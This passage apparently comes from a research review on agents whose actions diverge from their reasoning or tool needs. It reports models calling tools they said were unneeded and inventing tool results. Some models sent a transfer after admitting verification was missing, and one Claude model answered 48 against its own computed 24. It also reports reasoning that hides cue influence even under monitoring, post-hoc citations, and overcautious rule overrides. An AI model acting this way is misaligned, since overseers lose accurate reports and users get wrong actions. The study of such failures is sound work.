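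These experiments are stronger evidence of a shared internal switch for tool calls than the reasoning-model results are, but the switch controls only whether a call begins. Gong and colleagues did not test whether the model picked the right tool or filled in its arguments correctly. Their main model wrote no reasoning, so the experiments can't show what reasoning would have changed.

### Needing a tool and calling one

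A model's activations can also contain information about whether it needs a tool, as distinct from whether it will call one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, counted a tool as necessary if the model failed the task without it. In six Qwen3 and Llama models, a probe predicted this before the model wrote anything, with AUROCs from 0.89 to 0.96. The models' actual calls matched need much less closely. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks.

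Telling the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool reduced necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call. Sun and colleagues did better by using the probe to choose the reply's opening sentence, which stated either that the model could answer without a tool or that it needed one. Averaged over the six models, this cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

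Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tested whether four Qwen3 and Llama models call tools only when they need them, using 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. Each model first tried every question ten times without tools, and a tool counted as necessary if any of the ten answers was wrong. When then given a calculator or a search tool, the models skipped a necessary call or made an unnecessary one on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions, depending on the model.

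These totals combine two kinds of error. An unnecessary calculator call wastes a little time, but omitting a necessary one can produce a wrong answer. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made an unnecessary call in 38.2% of cases and omitted a necessary one in only 3.5%, while Llama-3.2-3B omitted a necessary call in 39.0%.

To find out where the process failed, Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a tool was needed and another to predict whether the model would call one. In most mismatches, the first probe was right about whether a tool was needed, but the model did the opposite. They call this a knowing-doing gap. The two probes' weights pointed in almost unrelated directions at the last token of the question, in the late layers that determine what the model writes next. The same was true in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

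When Cheng and colleagues made Qwen3-8B follow the need probe, forcing or blocking the call as it indicated, the mismatch fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on new arithmetic problems and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. The information was therefore useful, but it may not amount to "knowing". Long sums are harder than short ones, so a probe can partly predict failure from a sum's length even if the model doesn't represent its own ability. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty is visible on the surface of arithmetic problems, and their probe was weaker on factual questions, where difficulty is mostly not visible in this way.

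They also asked the models to first write "yes" or "no" to whether a tool was necessary. The answers predicted the real need poorly, but the models mostly acted in line with them. Qwen3-8B contradicted its own answer on only 2.1% of the arithmetic problems, and on 49.3% of them it made a different decision than it had when it wasn't asked. A written judgment, even a bad one, seems to have strongly influenced the action.

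### Whether reasoning closes the gap

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares the tools that 18 models name for a task with the tools they use. Its 1,076 tasks need tools throughout, only for some parts, or not at all. In one setting, a model names the tools a task needs without doing the task. In the other, it does the task and can call any tools. The paper measures the gap between the two as the percentage of tasks where the model named the right tools but used the wrong ones, minus the percentage where it named the wrong tools but used the right ones.

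On tasks that needed tools throughout, the version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning had a gap of 42.58 points (43.87 − 1.29), compared with 1.96 points (4.31 − 2.35) for the reasoning version. This is the strongest evidence for the view that reasoning helps a model act on what it can already state, although the two versions' training may also differ in other ways.

This result isn't typical of the whole benchmark. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before acting, had a gap of 44.51 points on the same tasks. GPT-5's gap was 72.55 points on tasks that needed tools for only some parts. A small gap can be misleading because the two kinds of error cancel out. GPT-4o's gap on those mixed tasks was exactly zero, but it both named and used the wrong tools in 89.4% of them.

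Reasoning helped least when the right action was to call no tool. On these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap was 8.55 points without reasoning and 33.67 points with it. With reasoning, it correctly said that no tool was needed but called one anyway in 42% of these tasks. If the shop's agent behaved like this with its refund tool, it could write that no refund was due and still issue one.

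## Whether the action matches the reasoning

An agent can correctly conclude that no refund is due and then issue one. It can also go wrong earlier. It might count 33 days, conclude that the refund is due anyway, and pay it. The action then matches the conclusion, but the conclusion contradicts the reasoning. Comparing the day count with the payment would reveal a mismatch in both cases, but not where it arose. Researchers have therefore started to test separately whether the conclusion follows from the reasoning and whether the action follows from the conclusion.

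### From conclusion to action in poker

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) measured both by having Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each play 200 hands of Texas Hold'em poker. One prompt told the model to reason, then write the word DECISION followed by fold, check, call or raise, and then give the action in a format the game software could read.

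The action contradicted the tagged decision in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.4% for DeepSeek and 1.8% for Flash-Lite. Wang also used a program to find the conclusion without the tag, by searching the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and taking the last match. By that measure, the action contradicted the reasoning in 26.4% of cases for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. The program was mostly wrong, because reasoning that considers calling before settling on raising mentions both, and the program often picked the rejected option. It also found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's responses.

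This is an easy test, though, because the tag comes just before the action and the model mostly has to repeat one word. DeepSeek wrote a readable tag in only 62% of its responses, and the 1.4% figure excludes the rest. The result shows that these models rarely change their choice from one line to the next. They might be less likely to act on a conclusion they reached early in a long text.

In unusual conditions, a model's action can contradict its reasoning even when the two are only a line apart. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes a geometry problem from the model's training. The model repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24, wrote that it kept typing 48 by accident, and gave 48 as its final answer. The training process had mistakenly rewarded 48 for this problem, and Anthropic traced the answer to a feature in the network that was active while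 the model was still reading the question. Anthropic did not see episodes like this in ordinary pilot use.

### From reasoning to conclusion in poker

To test the earlier part of the path, Wang had Haiku play another 150 hands and write four labelled lines before each action: its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. Equity is the player's estimated chance of winning. Pot odds are the cost of staying in as a share of the pot after the player has paid:

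pot odds = cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling)

If the pot holds 100 chips and a call costs 20, the pot odds are 20/120, or about 0.167. The rule in the prompt was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and it restated the rule correctly. Its equity was above the threshold for a raise, 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217, so the rule required a raise. Haiku instead decided to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents", and then called. The action matched the decision, but the decision didn't follow from the rule and numbers Haiku had just stated.

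Haiku's decisions agreed with a reference action, which Wang computed by simulation, 62.1% of the time. Wang could sort 653 of the disagreements by cause:

- In 37.8%, the input was wrong, because Haiku's equity estimate was more than 0.15 away from the simulated value.
- In 33.4%, Haiku misapplied the rule, as in the example.
- The other 28.8% were close calls near a threshold.

Haiku misapplied its rule, so anyone who read the rule and Haiku's numbers would have predicted a different decision. The decision wasn't necessarily bad poker, because the rule is crude and a good player might well call with that hand.

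In 99.5% of the 218 misapplications, Haiku was too cautious, calling, checking or folding when the rule required a raise. Its equity was above the threshold by 0.19 on average, so these weren't near misses. Wang argues that a model that simply couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions. But a raise is the boldest move available, so any departure from it counts as cautious, which weakens this argument. If the rule required a raise most of the time, even random errors would be mostly cautious.

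A follow-up experiment is better evidence that Haiku was hedging. Wang instructed Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without adding caveats about the quality of the hand. Haiku then misapplied the rule in 6.8% of decisions, down from 13.9%, and its agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Haiku could evidently do the comparison in many of the cases where it had overridden the result. Putting the rule in a prompt that asked for no written reasoning did not reliably help any of the three models.

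DeepSeek-Reasoner, which was trained to reason, misapplied the rule in 3.1% of its decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku in the original run. Its errors came mostly from poor equity estimates and close decisions.

In the refund example, an agent would fail in the same way if it counted 23 days, restated the 30-day rule, and then refused the refund because the case "seems borderline". Software that compares the refusal with the agent's stated conclusion would find nothing wrong.

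### Correct diagnoses and poor decisions

Newer models show a similar weakness in longer tasks. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 on ordering stock for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks. Each model had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port, from noisy weekly figures and explain every order in writing. All four models named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually in the week the problem began.

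Their results differed much more than their diagnoses. Deb and Krishnan scored each run as

skill = (C_base − C_agent) / (C_base − C_ref)

where C_agent is what the model spent, C_base is the cost of a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs, and C_ref is the cost of a reference program that sees the same weekly figures as the model. In one run the three costs were $8,539, $9,101 and $6,932, which gives a skill of 562/2,169, or 0.26. On average GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.13 and −0.23, so ignoring the warning signs would have been cheaper than what they did about them, even though they named problems slightly sooner than the other two.

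Some of the shortfall may arise because the reference program had the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the models had only a description in words.

The models made mistakes in both directions, ordering too little and too much. In one run, Claude correctly diagnosed a congested port. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already on their way, even though those units were stuck behind the congestion. Ordering nothing matched Claude's stated conclusion, but Claude had reached that conclusion without accounting for its own diagnosis. Faced with a two-week canal closure, DeepSeek ordered 80 more units when it already had 117 in transit and was selling about 20 a week.

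During long disruptions, models still ran short of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks in which they had named a real problem. These figures overstate how often models failed to act, because models tend to notice the serious problems. Across all runs, Claude ran short in 34% of the weeks in which it diagnosed a problem correctly and in 19% of the weeks in which it missed one.

A small gap between knowledge and action isn't always a good sign. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) examined cancer treatment decisions and counted cases where a model had the relevant knowledge but didn't commit to a decision. The most cautious model, Qwen 3.6-Plus, had the largest gap, at 9.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a gap of only 3.1% because it committed more readily, often to the wrong treatment.

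### Phone agents

Actions in poker are single words. An agent that operates a phone looks at a screenshot, writes a thought, and then has to produce something like a tap at a particular point on the screen. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, studied such agents on three sets of recorded tasks where the correct action at every step was known. They asked whether the agent's action was correct and whether the action implied by its thought was correct, which gives two kinds of mismatch:

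- An execution gap is a step where the thought implies the correct action but the agent does something else.
- A reasoning gap is a step where the agent acts correctly but its thought implies something else.

The table gives both as shares of all steps, with the execution gap first. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
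| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5% / 9.4% | 2.3% / 8.1% | 8.7% / 3.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9% / 4.7% | 15.3% / 2.1% | 5.5% / 5.4% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3% / 5.1% | 21.8% / 2.9% | 12.3% / 4.7% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2% / 5.8% | 18.3% / 2.6% | 10.4% / 6.2% |

Execution gaps were larger in most cases. The main exception was AgentCPM-GUI, whose developers had trained it on Chinese apps like those in CAGUI. Dong and colleagues suspect that such training teaches a model to choose actions directly from the screen, bypassing its written thought.

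Larger models did somewhat better. Both gaps shrank with size when Dong and colleagues compared UI-TARS models of 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on AndroidControl. They report an execution gap still above 10% at 72 billion parameters, but elsewhere in the paper they list about 9% for two 7-billion-parameter versions on the same benchmark, so the exact level is unclear. GUI-Owl's execution gap fell with size on two of the task sets and rose on the third.

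These rates depend on how a model interprets each thought. Dong and colleagues used AgentCPM-GUI as an evaluator, having it predict the action each thought implied from the thought and the screenshot. On samples where two people agreed about the right verdict, the evaluator matched them 77% to 94% of the time. Its error rate for GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI was about 21%, nearly as large as the execution gap it was measuring. Because it had the screenshot, the evaluator may also have filled in the correct action when the thought was vague, which would make execution gaps look more common.

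The matching rule was strict too. In one case, an agent looking for podcasts in the New York Times app wrote that it would click the back arrow in the top left, but pressed the phone's back button. The recorded answer was the phone's button, so this counted as a reasoning gap, although the thought and the action had the same purpose.

Developers can train a model to keep its reasoning and actions consistent. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) added a reward for thoughts that match the action, and contradictions became less common. The evaluation used the same criteria as the reward, so it doesn't show whether people would find the thoughts more consistent.

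### Swapping an agent's reasoning

None of these studies changed the reasoning to see whether the action would change with it. *Computation, Not Memory* did so with a small file system, using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked one. At the start, it saw whether each file was locked. Three times during the eight turns, it received a message naming a file whose lock had changed, without the new setting. The agent had to work out the current setting from the history. For example, a file that started unlocked and was named in two messages was unlocked again.

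Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much of its earlier text stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning cut the rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. Qwen3-8B also completed more of its runs with reasoning (about 75%, compared with 44% without), so the agents didn't lower the rate by avoiding the task. Reasoning also reduced these violations in Qwen3 models of every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

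To find out what in the reasoning helped, the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at 400 saved points and put different text in front of its next command:

| Text before the command | Attempts aimed at a locked file |
|---|---|
| None | 48.8% |
| Dots, as long as the model's reasoning | 46.6% |
| A correct list of every file's lock and location | 31.7% |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8% |

The rates are imprecise because each comes from between 43 and 101 attempts. Still, the model often moved a file that was marked as locked in the list in front of it. It also made more attempts with the list than without it, so the total number of violations didn't fall. Having the right facts was not enough to prevent violations, and the model's own reasoning presumably helped because there the model also worked out what to do about those facts.

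The researchers then built pairs of histories that were identical except for whether one file started out locked. Using its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the file in the 114 histories where it was locked. When they gave the model the reasoning it had written for the matching history where the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 of the 114, even though the prompt still contained the correct lock state. When they kept the reasoning fixed and switched the history, the model's choice of whether to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

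Qwen3-8B behaved the same way when the lock had changed once since the start. It moved the locked file in 39 of 122 cases with swapped reasoning and in 4 with its own. Qwen3.5-9B followed swapped reasoning when the lock had never changed, but hardly at all when the lock had changed.

Editing only the sentences about the lock changed the move in just one pair. The action seems to have depended more on the plan the reasoning reached than on any single fact in it. The same could happen in the test that changes 33 to 23 in the refund agent's reasoning. If the reasoning still contains a later decision to refuse, the agent may refuse regardless of the number, even if the number originally led to that decision.

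### Notes that go out of date

Reasoning that was right when the agent wrote it can become wrong later. Suppose a customer asks about a refund on day 29 of a 30-day window, and the agent notes that the order is eligible. When the customer comes back three days later to request the refund, that note is still in the conversation but is no longer true.

*Computation, Not Memory* tested Qwen3-8B in 75 cases where it had correctly noted that a file was unlocked and a message then announced that the file's lock had changed. Without fresh reasoning, the model moved the newly locked file in 31 cases. It did so in 10 when the researchers removed its notes and left only the history of commands and messages, so the notes had made it worse at responding to the change.

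Fresh reasoning only partly corrected this, and Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 of 75 cases with the notes in place. In all 21, an earlier message had announced a change to the same file, and the model's reasoning concluded that the file was unlocked. It may have confused the new message with the old one. In a rerun, numbering the messages and stating that each was a separate event cut the errors from 26 to 13. Qwen3.5-9B often checked the file's lock before acting, which is safer.

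Earlier reasoning helped when nothing had changed since the model wrote it. In sixteen-turn runs, keeping all of it lowered Qwen3-8B's violations from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the model also reasoned at every turn. In eight-turn runs, keeping it made almost no difference.

### Beliefs and actions in a grid

The list of locks showed that a model can have accurate information and act against it. Okcu and colleagues tried to put a number on this for gpt-oss-20b in their key-and-door grid. They used probes to estimate what the model's activations implied about its position, the key and the door, and they inferred how much the model valued each situation from the moves it tended to choose. The belief-action gap of a move a is then

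R = max E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)]

where g is the value of the situation a move leads to, E averages over the places where the agent might be, and the maximum is over all four moves. Suppose an agent is 80% likely, by its own estimated belief, to be in a cell where moving right is worth 3 and moving up is worth 1. Otherwise it is in a cell where right is worth 0 and up is worth 2. Moving right has an expected value of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4, and moving up has 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. If the other two moves are worth less and the agent goes up, the gap is 1.2.

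Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 after the model had reasoned. Better tracking of the model's position doesn't seem to explain the smaller gap, because the probes' accuracy in identifying its exact cell fell from 34.8% to 13.1%.

These figures are rough. The inferred values predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves in new situations after reasoning and 29.2% before it, compared with 25% for guessing. A vaguer belief can also shrink the gap by itself, because averaging over many possible cells makes the four moves look more alike.

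Okcu and colleagues tested this more directly by questioning the model about the grid at points during its reasoning. Its preferred move changed between consecutive points 682 times, but in only 14 of those cases any of its answers about the current state changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In three cases they describe, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked the way it was about to go, and then went that way. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) likewise found that models playing strategic games acted poorly on beliefs they had stated.

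Text that recommended an action did change the model's choice. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct. When the model's confidence in its current choice was below 70%, it always switched. At 95% or above, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. Like the swapped reasoning in the file system, this shows that the written text influences the action, so a bad sentence can cause a bad action.

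### Why the results differ

A poker agent contradicted its stated decision about once in 140 times, while some phone agents seemed to do so at one step in five. Part of the difference comes from the kind of action, since turning "tap the confirm button" into coordinates takes a separate skill that repeating the word "call" does not. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) tested one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and changed only how it had to express its actions. The model made the most errors, 43%, when it had to give screen coordinates instead of naming or numbering the item. Some of the execution gaps in phone agents are therefore probably missed taps, where the intended action matched what the agent had written but the coordinates were wrong.

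A robot's actions are even further from text. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) edited the written reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. The edits changed its gripper commands about a fifth to a quarter of the time, but not in the direction the new text called for. Reversing the sentence about whether to grasp the object had less effect than replacing the reasoning with gibberish. The refund agent is closer to the poker player when it chooses between paying and refusing, but when it has to fill in an order number and an amount, there are more ways to get the action wrong after reaching the right conclusion.

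The studies also differ in how they establish what the reasoning implied. Wang read it from a tag, Dong and colleagues relied on another model's interpretation, and Okcu and colleagues calculated it from estimated beliefs and values. Each added layer of interpretation can produce mismatches that aren't in the agent, and Haiku's 26.4% shows how large that effect can be. A shop can check whether its agent does what it decides by having it write the decision in a fixed form, such as "REFUND: NO", and comparing that with the tool call.

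The model also matters, and not only its size. Haiku reasoned its way out of following a rule almost four times as often as DeepSeek-Reasoner. Two Qwen models of about the same size, from successive generations, responded differently to the same swapped reasoning after a lock had changed. A low mismatch rate in one model is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in the next, and a shop that upgrades its agent would have to measure the rate again.

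## Invented tools and unreported influence from tool results

An agent can also act on a tool result it invented. Suppose a configuration error removes the tool that the shop's agent uses to look up orders. The agent should say that it can't check the delivery date, but it might instead make up a lookup and a date, then count the days from that date correctly. Even when the tool works, something else in the order record could influence the decision without appearing in the agent's reasoning.

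### When the needed tool is missing

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether training a model to reason makes it more likely to invent tools. They chose 296 tools and had GPT-4o write requests that each required one particular tool. In one test, the request named the tool but the model had no tools. In the other, the model had only one, irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both was to say the necessary tool was missing. A judging model flagged any response that made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

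Yin and colleagues then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B to use tools. One called tools directly, while the other had to write its reasoning first. Both versions had the same training data, reward and settings.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Score on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
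| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The version that reasoned first followed instructions nearly as well as the original model, so a general decline in instruction-following doesn't explain the increase. Training on GSM8K math problems, which involved no tools, also made the failures more common.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step matters most, rather than reinforcement learning in general. But the version that reasoned first also learned more from its training. Its score on tool-use tasks doubled, while the other version's rose by about a quarter. A model that has learned to call tools better may be more inclined to call one that isn't there, whether or not it reasons. Separating the two explanations would require comparing versions that were equally good at using tools.

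Switching reasoning on in an already trained model had a smaller effect. With no tool available, Qwen3-8B's failure rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, which is four more responses out of 296, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 5.1% to 8.8%. With an irrelevant tool, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, the only large increase, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 46.6% to 50.7%.

Yin and colleagues tested two remedies on the model that reasoned first. Telling it not to use any tool it hadn't been given only lowered its failure rate when no tool was available from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but also cut the score on tool-use tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues call this kind of trade-off unavoidable, but two remedies tested on one small model are limited evidence for such a strong claim.

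### Missing and renamed tools in stronger models

The strongest models of early 2026 usually held back when a tool they needed was missing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. In one of the eight categories, which was the easiest on average, the second version lacked a tool that the agent needed. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled both versions correctly in 96.7% of these pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 86.1%, GPT-5.5 in 75.4% and GPT-5.1 in 40.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 held back without the tool in every pair where they had completed the version with it.

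The main results don't include a comparison of the same model with reasoning on and off, so they neither confirm nor refute the effect Yin and colleagues describe. Not every failure involved an invented tool. In some runs, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a tool for verifying a transfer was missing, then sent $500 anyway in the simulated bank.

Recent models do worse at choosing tools when the right one has an unfamiliar name. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct tool with one that did the same job but had a different name. Four recent strong models chose a wrong or unavailable tool 3.9% to 8.6% of the time with the standard names, and 19.6% to 31.4% of the time with the new ones.

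The likely cause is habit. When Qi and colleagues asked six models to make calls without showing them a list of tools, the models tended to produce the same tool name repeatedly. The stronger this preference was, the more often a model made errors when the real list conflicted with it. Five existing remedies reduced errors with the standard tools but increased them in most of the altered setups, and none lowered the average error rate. Qi and colleagues' own method, designed to direct the model's attention to the current list, did lower it.

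If the shop renames its refund tool, the agent may therefore keep calling the old name. That mistake is easy to notice because the harness has no tool by that name and can return an error. If the model also makes up the tool's output and carries on, the shop is less likely to notice, because the harness receives no call to reject.

Reasoning can make some kinds of fabrication less common, and it doesn't always worsen a model's choice of tools. *HalluHard* (2026) measured hallucination in conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and code. Reasoning lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2, but DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. Web search helped more, though many hallucinations remained. It lowered the rate from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, and from 60.0% to 30.2% for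 Claude Opus 4.5.

### Cues that arrive in a tool result

Hint tests usually put the hint in the user's message, but agents get much of their information from tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hint's location makes a difference. They ran their 5,100-sample test, FACE-Eval, on 15 open-weight models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

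In one scenario, the model answers a question about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue suggests that the user is liberal or conservative. The same cue appears either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. Some cues summarize the user's political leaning, while others are raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer it.

One judging model decided whether the answer took the side that the cue favoured. Separately, it decided whether the reasoning stated an intention to tailor the answer to the user. This is a stricter standard than in most hint tests, because merely mentioning the preference isn't enough. If F is the share of answers that follow the cue, and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the intention, the rate of unreported influence is

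U = F × (1 − V)

For example, if half of the answers follow the cue and this is stated in the reasoning for 60% of them, U is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

All 15 models stated the intention less often when the cue came from a tool. Unreported influence was higher for tool results in every model, by 3 percentage points in Gemma 4-E4B and 21 in Qwen 3.5-27B. The five largest models had gaps of 6 to 17 points. Models were also less likely to state the intention when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

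Instructions didn't reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute all relevant information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In the three Qwen models, it narrowed mostly because unreported influence from the user's message increased. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. More reasoning reduced unreported influence in the two gpt-oss models but had no clear effect in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

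Some of the measured influence may be coincidence. Each scenario has cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would appear to follow it half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model had not taken a firm position without the cue, but a model that leaned weakly to one side could still match some cues by chance. If models ignore tool results more often than user messages, these chance matches would exaggerate the gap.

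The experiment also supplied the tool call instead of letting the model make it, and tested answers rather than further actions. A second judging model confirmed the overall pattern but found stated intentions more often. The result still matters for the shop, because its agent might refuse a borderline refund after reading the remark "customer has complained twice" in an order record, be influenced by that remark, and mention only the delivery date.

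### Whether answers rest on what the tool returned

A model can also write reasoning that doesn't reflect the evidence it has retrieved. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) examined search agents trained with rewards for correct final answers. The agents' searches matched their reasoning well, but the reasoning reflected the search results less well. On this second measure, two 7-billion-parameter agents scored only 0.564 and 0.586 on HotpotQA.

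*AgentAbstain* reports the same problem in tasks where the reason to hold back emerged only from a tool result, such as two contradictory records. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent went ahead after receiving the warning sign.

These studies don't show whether writing out the reasoning makes an answer better supported by the evidence. Testing this requires keeping the evidence fixed and changing only the reasoning. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* frames the question this way, comparing answers that follow written reasoning with answers given alone or after edited reasoning. A positive effect would make written reasoning a useful way to steer an agent towards its evidence. Without one, an agent could discuss its search results carefully and still give an answer no better supported than if it had written no reasoning.

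A citation doesn't prove that the model used the source. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, studied models that write an answer first and then attach a passage that looks close enough. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful in this sense. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they started from. An unfaithful citation may still support the claim, but many citations don't support their claims at all. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites an evaluation of deep research agents, which search many sources and write reports. Their citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%.

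### The tool-use tax

Using a tool can make a model's answers worse even when the tool works. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, gave three models GSM8K problems, most with extra sentences that were on topic but didn't help solve the problem. The models either reasoned in writing or worked as agents with a calculator. Qwen3-4B solved 85.4% of the problems by reasoning in writing and 52.1% as an agent. Qwen3-32B fell from 91.4% to 75.8%, and GPT-4.1-mini from 90.7% to 76.6%.

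To locate the loss, Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the agent one at a time. They first made the model write in the format for tool calls without giving it any tools. Then they let it make calls that returned nothing useful, and finally they connected the real calculator. For Qwen3-4B, the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were

−0.6 (format) − 54.2 (calling) + 21.4 (working calculator) = −33.4

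They call the loss from the calling procedure a tool-use tax. The total is more reliable than the breakdown, because part of the 54.2-point loss could come from dummy results misleading the model rather than from the procedure. The extra sentences don't seem to be the main cause of the gap, since Qwen3-4B, when working as an agent, did almost as badly on the original problems (51.2%, compared with 91.0% by reasoning).

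The calculator also added little that the models couldn't do themselves. Of the problems that a model solved with the working calculator but not with the dummy one, it could solve at least 89.6% by written reasoning alone. On HotpotQA questions, the agents, which had search tools, scored only 0.6 to 2.5 points lower than plain reasoning.

In one version of the GSM8K test, the calculator returned the correct final answer, but GPT-4.1-mini still got 18% of the problems wrong. In most of the two Qwen models' remaining errors, the last tool output was correct. A correct tool result in the record therefore doesn't guarantee that the model used it.

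Zhang and colleagues recovered part of the loss with a small classifier that decided whether the agent could stop or had to use its tools again. Combined with a prompt to reflect after each calculation, the classifier recovered about three-quarters of the loss for Qwen3-4B but only about 5% for GPT-4.1-mini.

The tax matters most on problems that a model could solve unaided, but models need the tool for the rest. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) let two Qwen3 reasoning models run code on long problems and then disabled the tool. Although the models could still see their earlier work, they got the next step right at most 0.4% of the time, which was no better than guessing.

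### Better answers with weaker arguments

Tools can also raise accuracy while making the argument for the answer worse. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) call this tool-induced myopia in *From Proof to Program*, a Megagon Labs study accepted at the ACL 2026 conference on language processing. They compared seven models' solutions, with and without a code interpreter, to 1,000 competition math problems for which Python code was useful but not sufficient.

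Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with the tool. The largest gain was o4-mini's, at 19.3 points. In a typical flawed solution, the model found the minimum of an expression by testing many values numerically. The answer and every number the code returned were correct, but the solution lacked the required proof that no smaller value existed.

To compare the reasoning, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues kept only solutions with correct answers and had GPT-5 judge whether the solution with the tool or the one without it had fewer errors. GPT-5 chose the solution without the tool 52.4% of the time on average, and 58.6% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini, the highest rate. But for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, it chose the solution with the tool more often. Solutions with the tool left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solutions, compared with 46.2% for solutions without it.

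The kinds of error changed more clearly. With the tool, the models made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more errors of logic and more unjustified assumptions. The gap also tended to widen as the number of tool calls rose, although difficult problems may require more calls and also be harder to argue well. The researchers read 70 solutions that their measures had marked as high-risk and found the flaw in 54.3% of them. Because these solutions were selected for high risk, that figure is not an estimate for solutions in general.

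Models may write less reasoning when a tool does some of the work. *ReVision* (2026) reports that on six sets of questions about images, access to tools shortened the reasoning per turn by 60.5% to 89.8%, counting only turns that contained reasoning. Shorter reasoning gives a reader less to check, though it isn't necessarily worse.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that adding one sentence that told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints improved its reasoning but lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training on pairs of stronger and weaker solutions improved the reasoning and raised accuracy slightly, to 27.6%.

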